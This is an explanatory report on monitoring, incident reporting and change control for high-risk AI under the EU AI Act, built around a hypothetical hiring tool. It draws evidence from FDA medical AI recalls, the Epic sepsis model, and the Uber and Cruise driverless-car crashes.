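Much of the data will have to come from employers, but Article 72 does not specify what they must hand over, so the company should settle this in its contracts. It should also ask for copies of the relevant logs in good time, since employers need to keep them for only six months.

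The July 2026 amendments changed only paragraph 3 of Article 72. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for monitoring plans, but the template due by 2 September 2027 will be voluntary, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The monitoring plan is still compulsory and is part of the technical documentation.

It is less clear when the monitoring duty begins. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for both monitoring and incident reporting. However, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and section 1 contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply in December 2027, there is arguably no stand-alone system for the monitoring duty to cover. A company that already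 sells a hiring tool should start monitoring anyway, because it will need figures from normal operation to recognise a later change.

### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. For the hiring tool, a breach of fundamental rights obligations matters most.

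The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest dates depend on the kind of incident:

| Incident | Time limit after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

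The provider may send an incomplete report first if it needs more time to investigate. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. For some systems, including those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, the report goes to the EU's AI Office instead, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

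The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require providers to report a breach only if it significantly interferes with fundamental rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. A single misread CV would therefore not be reportable, but systematically low scores for foreign diplomas might be. This limit would spare authorities many minor reports, but the draft does not specify how many people must be affected, so each provider has to decide.

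The two-day limit could apply if the tool discriminates in several countries. A widespread infringement includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states, if it harms people's collective interests. All the tool's customers use the same scoring model, so a bias in it could easily affect people in several countries. But the draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. It is unclear whether fair access to jobs also counts, so a careful company would prepare to report within two days.

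The deadlines also depend on when someone becomes aware of the incident. Nobody can recognise a pattern of discrimination from one rejection, so a company that never analyses rejections by group might never become aware of the pattern. That company would probably still breach its duty to monitor.

Deployers, such as employers, also have to report serious incidents. Under the draft guidance, they should inform the provider within 24 hours of identifying one, and then the authorities. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

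### Correcting the system without destroying evidence

A provider may have to correct a system even if no serious incident has occurred. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must "immediately" make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes the system out of use at existing customers, as has happened with medical AI and driverless cars. The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

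The article doesn't specify a number of days. The company has little excuse for delay with an online hiring tool, because it can switch off scoring for a particular kind of CV at every employer within minutes.

After a serious incident, a quick repair can destroy evidence. Article 73 forbids the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. The draft guidance lists software updates and changes to settings or log files among the alterations to consider. The provider should therefore save the faulty version and its logs, send the authorities an incomplete first report and then make the repair, all of which it could do on the same day.

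Neither article mentions reopening decisions that the system has already influenced, so the company's plan should state how staff will find the applications that the tool misjudged and ask employers to reconsider them.

### What should trigger a review

A review every six or twelve months can catch slow changes that nobody has noticed. Some events should start one at once:

| Event | Example for the hiring tool | First step |
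|---|---|---|
| An incident missing from the list of scenarios | The tool scores an applicant's cover letter and ignores her CV | Add the scenario and look for similar cases |
| A shift in inputs | Applicants start writing CVs with AI, and the average length doubles | Reread a fresh sample of rejected applications |
| A new group of users | Small firms without personnel staff start buying the tool | Check whether their staff review rejections as the file assumes |
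| A changed component | The supplier updates the language model that reads CVs | Repeat the tests before the new version scores real applicants |
| A new misuse | Logs show that an employer is scoring warehouse applicants | Block this use and look for it at other employers |

A shift in inputs is a useful early warning because the company can measure it without knowing which scores were wrong. It can measure the length of CVs on the day they arrive, but someone has to read the applications to judge whether the tool made errors. A shift does not prove that errors have increased, since longer CVs might even make the tool's scores more accurate.

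Where possible, the plan should use numbers to define what triggers a review. For example, the company could start a review if recruiters at any large employer overturn fewer than 1 in 200 of the tool's rejections in a month. This might mean that the tool has become very accurate, or that the recruiters have stopped checking them.

### How long an increase in errors can go unnoticed

Suppose the hiring tool's error rate for applicants over 50 rises from 2% to 3%. The company rereads some of their applications each month and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate is still 2% (a one-sided 5% level). The number of cases it must check is:

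n = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,400

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In 1,400 cases, the company would expect 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one. Chance alone often moves such a count up or down by five or more, so the company would raise the alarm at about 37.

If applicants over 50 send 10,000 applications a year, the higher rate causes 100 additional errors a year. How many of them occur before the company has enough data depends on how much it checks:

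| Applications checked per month | Time needed | Additional errors in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Just under 3 months | About 23 |
| 50 | 28 months | About 233 |

Checking 500 applications a month at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, and checking 50 takes about four. Checking only 50 saves the company 38 hours a month, but a 50% increase in the error rate can then continue for more than two years.

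The calculation assumes that the company knows the old rate was exactly 2%. If it has to estimate both rates from samples, it needs about 3,000 cases from before the rise and 3,000 from after it. Larger rises take fewer cases to detect. If the old rate is known, a rise from 2% to 4% takes only about 390.

Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the company tests each month's data separately at the 5% level, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if nothing has changed. Statistical methods designed for repeated checks can control that chance. The company could also accept a one-in-five chance of a false alarm at each check instead of one in twenty, which would reduce the number of cases it needs from about 1,400 to 680. This may be reasonable for the hiring tool, since staff would spend only a few days rereading after a false alarm, while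 applicants would lose jobs if the company failed to detect a rise.

### Applicants who leave no trace

These calculations only work if someone rereads rejected applications, because the data employers already collect are mostly about people they hired. If the tool starts rejecting good applicants over 50, the performance of new staff may not change, since other good applicants take the jobs. The rejected applicants rarely know they have reason to complain.

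Rereading has limits too, because a recruiter can't tell from the CV alone how well the applicant would have done in the job. An employer could find out more by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants the tool recommends rejecting, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. If these applicants receive offers nearly as often as the others, the tool is rejecting too many good people. The extra interviews take time, but they also give some applicants a chance they would not have had.

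The company may not know who belongs to which group either. It can often estimate age from a CV, but not ethnic origin or disability. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process this sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if strictly necessary. Orrick reports that the 2026 amendments extended this permission to more kinds of AI systems and models. Safeguards include considering artificial or less sensitive data first, restricting access and deleting the data promptly.

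### Which changes make a new system

Repairs and updates prompted by monitoring can introduce new risks. Under the AI Act, a change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act's *Recital 128* treats the modified system as a new AI system that needs a new conformity assessment.

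Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates how hard this distinction is with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds an analysis of applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. Four smaller changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the software for all its vacancies.
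- It retrains the software on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift accuracy between groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the normal settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly.

The third change shows why a company can't review only its code, because an employer can alter who gets an interview just by adjusting the hiring tool's settings. The company could limit those settings to a range it has tested, so that an employer can't choose an untested one by accident.

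An employer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified tool. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, as amended, the original company must then give the employer enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the original company about the change. The company could add such a duty to its contracts. Otherwise, it may keep counting this employer's errors as evidence about the original version, which the employer no longer uses.

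Ten small updates that each raise the error rate by 0.1 percentage points would together raise it by a full point, even though each could pass a comparison with the version before it. The company should also compare every new version with the original release. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. Schnurr would weigh this against the burden on providers and wants routine changes to remain outside the rule. The views are Schnurr's own, but the think tank CERRE published the paper in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition of substantial modification.

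Older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties until someone substantially modifies them, so the definition of substantial modification also gives companies a reason to postpone improvements. EU guidance on product rules reduces this problem somewhat by treating software repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the guidance does not require the provider to repeat tests of aspects that the change did not affect.

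### Approving changes in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes before release. Under an explicit rule in the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition suggest the same holds for other planned updates.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three parts, which a hiring tool's provider could copy:

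| Part of the plan | What it contains | Possible entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the scoring model twice a year on new applications for the same jobs |
| Modification protocol | The data, training methods, tests, acceptance criteria and update procedure | Test on 3,000 unseen applications; release only if no group's error rate rises above its limit; keep the old version ready |
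| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together | Newer job titles get fairer scores, but the model may learn recruiters' recent biases |

The FDA reviews the plan before it authorises the device, but the AI Act lets providers of hiring software do the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the list of planned changes. A provider could be tempted to describe the changes so broadly that almost any update counts as planned. An entry such as "improvements to accuracy" should not be enough, because nobody could have assessed its risks in advance.

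A good plan can still miss effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and two others use its scores, one to advise on anaesthesia and one to set alarms on the ward. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it under a declared plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may work less well although nobody has changed them. The same could happen if a new version of the hiring tool gives lower scores overall and an employer's personnel software still hides applicants who score below 60. The company should tell employers about such shifts before an update, even if the ranking of applicants stays the same.

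### When another company updates the model

The hiring tool's company depends on its written agreement with the supplier for warning of updates to the language model that reads CVs. Article 25, as amended, explicitly requires such an agreement with suppliers of AI models. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

The Act lets the two firms set the terms, although the AI Office may publish voluntary model clauses. The company should ask for the right to stay on a fixed version, several months' notice before the supplier retires it, and a description of what changed. A small company may not have the bargaining power to get all this. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where nobody else can change it, but it would have to handle security and maintenance itself.

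Before switching, the company can run stored applications through both versions and compare the advice. If the versions disagree on 90 of 3,000 applications, recruiters who don't know which version gave which advice need to read only those 90 to judge which version is better. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the company still needs its regular samples.

The company might also want to try the new version on live applications. Schnurr notes that sending some users to an updated version could count either as testing or as putting a modified system into use. In the second case, the company might need a new conformity assessment. Another silent trial, in which the old version still produces the advice, avoids most of the risk to applicants.

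The company needs a way to detect when the supplier switches models without notice. It can send the same few hundred invented CVs through the tool every night and investigate when the scores change. If the new version fails the tests and the old one is no longer available, the plan should require the company to switch off scoring and send applications to recruiters.

### How many adverse events reach regulators

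Medical devices offer the best evidence on incident reporting, because US manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA for decades. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines reports about AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. The search covered more than 800 devices and found 943 reports, almost all of them about a handful of products, so most of the devices had no reports. Some may have caused no harm, but it is unlikely that hundreds of products in regular use never malfunctioned.

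Reports that do arrive often lack the information a regulator needs. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

Mistakes in how people use a device seem especially likely to go unreported. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 AI device safety events reported to the FDA. Only 7% involved problems with use, but these were about four times as likely to have harmed someone as the events involving device problems. Staff may find it easier to report a machine that shows an error message than a colleague who trusted a wrong result. For the hiring tool, this would mean many reports of unreadable CVs and few of recruiters who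 confirm rejections without reading the CVs.

None of these studies can measure the share of all adverse events that reached the FDA, because nobody knows how many occurred. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time, and the devices were not AI, so the share may be much higher today.

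Reports can also arrive late. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues examined over four million manufacturers' reports about all kinds of medical devices. The FDA received 71% within the usual 30-day limit, and about 9% took more than six months. Many of the rest had missing or invalid dates.

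Incident reports about hiring software will probably be less complete than those about medical software. A patient who gets the wrong treatment may become visibly ill, and a doctor may investigate why, but a wrongly rejected applicant usually applies elsewhere. The company that makes the hiring tool should therefore not enter "no incidents reported" in its file as evidence of safety unless it can also show how many rejected applications its staff reread.

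## Evidence from medical AI

When a plan prevents a failure, there is usually nothing to report. If the hiring tool's company finds and repairs the parsing fault before release, no applicant loses a job because of it, and nobody outside the company learns about it. A fault that the plan misses may end up in a recall notice or a newspaper. Collections of known failures therefore consist mostly of cases in which a plan did not work or nobody had made one.

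Researchers also rarely have a comparison group. Suppose 100 companies must have a plan, and products from five of them harm people. Without the plans, the number might have been fifty, or it might still have been five. To find out, researchers would need similar companies that aren't required to have a plan, but a law usually applies to every company in a field at once.

Known failures can still show where plans are weak. A failure can get past a plan in five ways, here with examples from the hiring tool:

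- The team did not list the scenario. Nobody thought of scanned CVs, for instance.
- The team listed the scenario but underrated it, because it had tested the parser only on tidy CVs.
- The control did not work. Recruiters were supposed to read every rejected application, but they stopped.
- The company knowingly accepted the risk. The rejected applicant is one of the 30 a year that it had judged acceptable.
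- The use changed after release. An employer started scoring warehouse applicants, or an update altered the scores.

The problems need different remedies. People at a second workshop might have thought of the scanned CVs, but the workshop would not have kept the recruiters reading. Harm from an accepted risk does not prove that anyone planned badly, since the company expected some harm.

Medical devices offer the closest test of such plans because their makers have long had to manage risks throughout a product's life. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages makers of device software to consider the risk management standard ISO 14971. Nearly all AI devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it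 on patients first. The evidence that AI devices help patients is therefore thin, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* suggests.

### How many AI devices had recalls

In a recall, a company removes a product from the market or corrects it. For software, the correction may be just an update. Companies start most recalls themselves.

For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's records in November 2024 for recalls of 950 AI devices. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). More than half of the recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although they came from a database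 run by the FDA, which is part of the department.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Part of this difference may be because many AI devices were new in 2024 and had not been on sale long enough for a late recall. Lee and colleagues estimated that only about 3.4% of devices have a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years.

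A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices up to August 2024. It found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, half of those within 458 days of authorisation. Both studies started from the FDA's public list of AI devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Ren and colleagues also looked for earlier warnings about each device in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some matches may have failed because product names differed, but reporting also has large gaps.

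Many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. Of the devices that combine software with hardware, such as scanners, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of those sold as software alone. The lower figure is the better guide for a product like the hiring tool.

### What went wrong

According to Lee and colleagues, diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls. Another 44 involved a delay or loss of function, and 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards.

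Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, looked one step further back, at the root causes on record for 162 recalls of AI devices. They compared these with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices:

| Root cause | AI devices | Other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
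| Company still investigating | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Process design | 7% | 2% |
| Process control | 7% | 11% |
| Use error | 1% | 1% |

Half of the AI recalls thus stem from design, the stage at which a risk management plan should have the most effect. But "software design" is a broad label that could cover a scenario nobody listed, one the team thought too rare to matter, or a safeguard that failed. Another seven recalls (4%) followed software changes or poor control over them.

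Chen and colleagues' figure for use error was only 1%, but Ren and colleagues found that problems with use were the most common kind of problem reported for recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. Among all devices with such reports, 39% were recalled, compared with 4% of the rest. Both results can be right because Chen and colleagues used root causes that come mainly from the manufacturers, while Ren and colleagues counted every problem reported for a device, whether or not it led to the recall. A manufacturer that redesigns a confusing screen may also record the cause as software design, although the harm began when a nurse misread the screen.

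### Clinical testing and recalls

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without any reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the medical field, the period of clearance and the type of company.

The newer study, by Ren and colleagues, found a similar gap, with recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. Most of the gap disappeared once they accounted for other features and reported problems. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges around the two estimates overlap almost completely. Their method pulls weakly supported effects towards zero, so it may understate a real benefit. Together, the two studies make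 it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they do not establish how large the effect is.

A study's existence is also little evidence of its quality. Of the 13 recalled devices that had a study, only four came with details of the study's design, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

Recalls are an awkward measure of failure because a company that checks its product carefully will find more faults, and therefore recall it more often, than one that waits for complaints. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too soon. These companies may also sell more units, so more people could notice a fault, and the analysis did not adjust for sales.

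Neither study compared the companies' risk management files. Clinical validation is only one part of what a plan might require, so the results cannot show whether a better plan leads to fewer recalls.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and can alert staff. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's patient record software, and hundreds of them adopted the model. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

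Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of sepsis cases.

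Doctors had already noticed many of the cases that the model found. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Wong told MedCity News (2021) that the model "only had minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do first, and that they had used a low alert level, suitable for a team that wants to check more patients. That level was within the range Epic recommended, and it cannot explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all possible alert levels.

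A better explanation is what Epic measured. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, describes two of Epic's choices. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated its start to the moment a doctor intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but Epic had tested how well the model predicts that doctors will recognise sepsis, while hospitals wanted help with the patients doctors miss.

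### How doctors' suspicions entered the score

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this explanation on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the AUC three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
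| Scores from before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture | 0.47 |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so most of the scores that made the model look accurate came too late to help. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the team, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the patient data probably reflected some of the doctors' suspicions.

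Researchers call this label leakage. The hiring tool would have the same fault if its data included a note that a recruiter had phoned the applicant. It could then predict very accurately who gets an interview but could not help anyone decide whom to phone. Testing on more applications would not reveal the fault, because they would contain the same clue.

Epic again disagreed. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published positive effects on patients. A model with a low AUC could still have such effects, since a hospital may combine its alerts with other checks. The Michigan studies measured accuracy and did not examine whether the alerts changed patient outcomes.

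### Use after the warning

The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes another study across several hospitals. The model did worse where a larger share of patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, so one hospital could not rely on another's results.

In December 2022, about eighteen months after the first Michigan study, a public health system in Houston switched on the original model. For *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits to its two emergency departments in 2023. The model flagged only 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct by that standard. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

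Most of these patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes. Ostermayer and colleagues think these patients probably differed a great deal from those in Epic's original data. They also note that the alerts may have prompted doctors to order antibiotics and tests, which could have changed both the scores and the timing.

Epic had meanwhile released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems:

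| | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, if the model catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. But between 74% and 87% of flagged patients across the sites did not develop sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set the alert level at 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

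The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. It therefore missed patients whose sepsis nobody treated, the ones an alarm should help most.

By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Whether the FDA regulated the model

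The model's legal status was unclear when Epic released it. Faruq and Deoras (2026) set out the history in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the advice itself. The FDA issued only draft guidance on this exception in 2017 and 2019. Until it published a final version in September 2022, some predictive tools "fell into a gray area", according to an article on the website of the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

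The 2022 guidance listed sepsis-alarm software as an example of a device, and the January 2026 version still does. Hospitals had been using such tools without FDA review. According to MedTech Dive, the agency first authorised an AI tool for sepsis, from another company, Prenosis, in April 2024. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) records that the FDA cleared another on 30 April 2026.

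The original Epic model therefore spread to hundreds of hospitals without device authorisation. Its history is evidence of what a developer's own assessment can miss, not of how well device regulation works. Regulation might have made a difference, since Prenosis, for example, had to submit a study of 750 people at three sites. But the Epic model could still have passed with a study that included scores from after treatment began, unless a reviewer had asked when each score was calculated.

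### A fault that Epic found itself

There are few documented cases in which an assessment caught a serious fault in time. In one, Epic's internal validation of the second version of the same model showed that scores from a patient's first hour in hospital varied too much if no blood count was available yet. Wong and colleagues report that Epic recommended discarding those scores.

This discovery was useful because a falsely low score could have reassured staff about a patient who was about to become gravely ill. Epic apparently made the discovery before release, though nobody outside the company seems to have measured how wrong the scores were.

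The drawback of this measure is that between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis at the four health systems had no reliable score before they met the criteria, because they did so within the first hour and without a blood count. Hospitals can shrink this gap by testing blood sooner. If they don't, staff have to recognise these patients without the model, and they need to know that a missing score does not mean low risk.

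### Sorting the cases

| Case | Likeliest way past the plan | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at Michigan was far below Epic's figures | Underrated | Epic used another definition of sepsis, by which its figures may have been correct |
| Alerts flagged patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis | Not listed | Epic may have known this and thought the alerts useful anyway |
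| The original model gave little warning in Houston | Use changed after release | The hospitals could have read the Michigan study and accepted the risk |
| Manufacturers recalled AI devices because of software design | Not listed or underrated | The label also covers safeguards that failed |
| Recalled devices had reports of problems with use | Control did not work | Users may have gone beyond the purpose the manufacturer stated |
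| Some sepsis patients get no early score from the second version | Knowingly accepted | Individual hospitals may not know about the gap |

Almost every row could move to another category, because the category depends on what the developer knew and wrote down before release. A researcher with the risk management file could check whether it listed the scenario, how the team had rated it and which control was meant to stop it. Companies seldom publish these files, and Epic may have had a thorough one or none at all.

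Even with the risk management files, researchers would be studying mainly products that had failed. They would also need the files of similar products that had not failed, because if the scenario lists in those files had the same gaps, the gaps would not explain the failures.

The EU's transition rules may eventually give researchers part of the missing comparison group. Since hiring tools released before December 2027 can stay exempt from Article 9, researchers could reread random samples of the applications that exempt and newer tools rejected, and compare the error rates. The newer tools would probably also use better models, so a lower error rate would not be due to risk management alone. The comparison would be fairest between tools released a few months before and after the deadline, as long as companies had not rushed their weakest products to market to avoid Article 9.

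## Evidence from driverless cars and AI agents

After a car crash, investigators can obtain a company's data and documents and interview its staff, so outsiders can sometimes learn what the developer had assessed. Cases involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo show, in varying detail, what each company knew beforehand. The EU AI Act did not apply to these cases, but the companies faced the same task of finding dangers in advance and controlling them.

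### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

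The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. Within the braking limits of its software, the car could have stopped in about 135 feet. It didn't brake because the software never detected that she was crossing. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, either stationary or moving along the next lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a path only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian.

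The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. By the end of that second, it was too late to avoid a collision, and Uber had designed the software to slow the car only gradually in such cases.

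That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads between junctions. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had met pedestrians crossing this way, and their training included such encounters. But the software's design did not allow for them. Uber's self-driving division also had no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

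Uber had also removed some of its protection against operators' mistakes. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. It seldom checked the videos of its operators, although it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. Another warning was that Uber's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents, most of them minor, while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety*.

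After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software account for pedestrians who cross between junctions. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber ran this simulation itself, knowing what had gone wrong. It reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it had also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour, and removing the delay might have caused more false alarms at the old speed.

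### Why the Cruise car moved on

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned a report on its own conduct from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical report from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into a single timeline:

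1. The software was tracking both the woman and the other car, but did not consider that they might collide. It lost reliable track of her about two seconds before the taxi hit her.
2. It then detected an unidentified object in its lane and braked, on the assumption that the object might be a person. The taxi had barely slowed when it hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and a front wheel ran over her.
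3. The taxi's own body blocked some of its sensors' view of her, which contributed to an error about where she was. The software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one.
4. Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull out of traffic after a side impact. The software also failed to register that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, as Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains.
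5. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging her.
6. It stopped after 20 feet because a wheel was slipping against her body and the software treated this as a fault. Without that, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

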